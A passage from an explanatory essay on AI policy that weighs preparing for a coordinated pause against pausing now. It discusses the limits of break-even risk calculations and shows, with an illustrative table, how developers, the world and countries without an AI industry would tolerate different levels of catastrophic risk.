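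IFP wants near-term policies to have benefits even if the risks prove small, and to avoid putting cautious countries at a disadvantage. An immediate pause by one country would put that country at a disadvantage, and would probably have no benefit if the risks proved small. Preparing for a joint pause meets both conditions if the preparation includes better testing and ways to check how other countries use their chips. IFP proposes moving computing power from the riskiest research to safety work and to customers if a threshold is crossed, which would reduce the losses from slowing down. On present evidence, the case for preparing is much stronger than the case for pausing now, but a leader who believes the starting risk is well above 8 percent could reasonably disagree.

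### Are such sums worth doing?

One objection is that these calculations make guesses look like measurements. A break-even risk of 0.9 percent sounds precise, although it came from three invented numbers. The calculations can also contain mistakes that few readers would notice. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extended Jones's model to include pauses, and Houlden later found an error in the code behind the table of optimal pauses. With the corrected code, a pause was optimal in some cases.

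But a leader who decides without figures relies on the same assumptions without stating them. Anyone who accepts the costs and benefits in the first example and approves the project is acting as if the risk were below 0.9 percent. Sullivan and Feldman (2026) made a similar point about strategy in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, writing that every confident argument depends on hidden assumptions about how AI will develop. Writing the assumptions down lets opponents see which one to challenge. Officials can still choose inputs that produce the answer they want, so a briefing should give the range of break-even risks and identify who chose each input.

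A more serious objection is that the people who would gain from AI are often not the people who bear the risk. The same invented project looks very different to different parties:

| Whose decision | Benefit | Cost | Loss in a disaster | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | $200 billion | $50 billion | $1 trillion, its whole value | 12.5% |
| The world as a whole | $500 billion | $50 billion | $50 trillion | 0.9% |
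| A country with no AI industry | $10 billion | nothing | $2.5 trillion | 0.4% |

The developer would accept about 14 times as much risk as the world should, because it cannot lose more than it is worth. Acemoglu and Lensman found the same problem in their model, where companies that bear only part of the damage adopt the technology too quickly. A tax matched to the harm each sector could cause would correct this, but setting it requires detailed knowledge of that harm. They also showed that a government can do better than leaving companies alone if it keeps the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

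Groups within a country may want different amounts of caution. Extra income matters more to poor people, so by Jones's reasoning they might accept a gamble that rich people would refuse. An elderly patient hoping for a cure might also accept it, while a healthy 20-year-old might not. Staff can do the calculation separately for each group, but the leader still has to decide how much one group's gain should count against another's risk.
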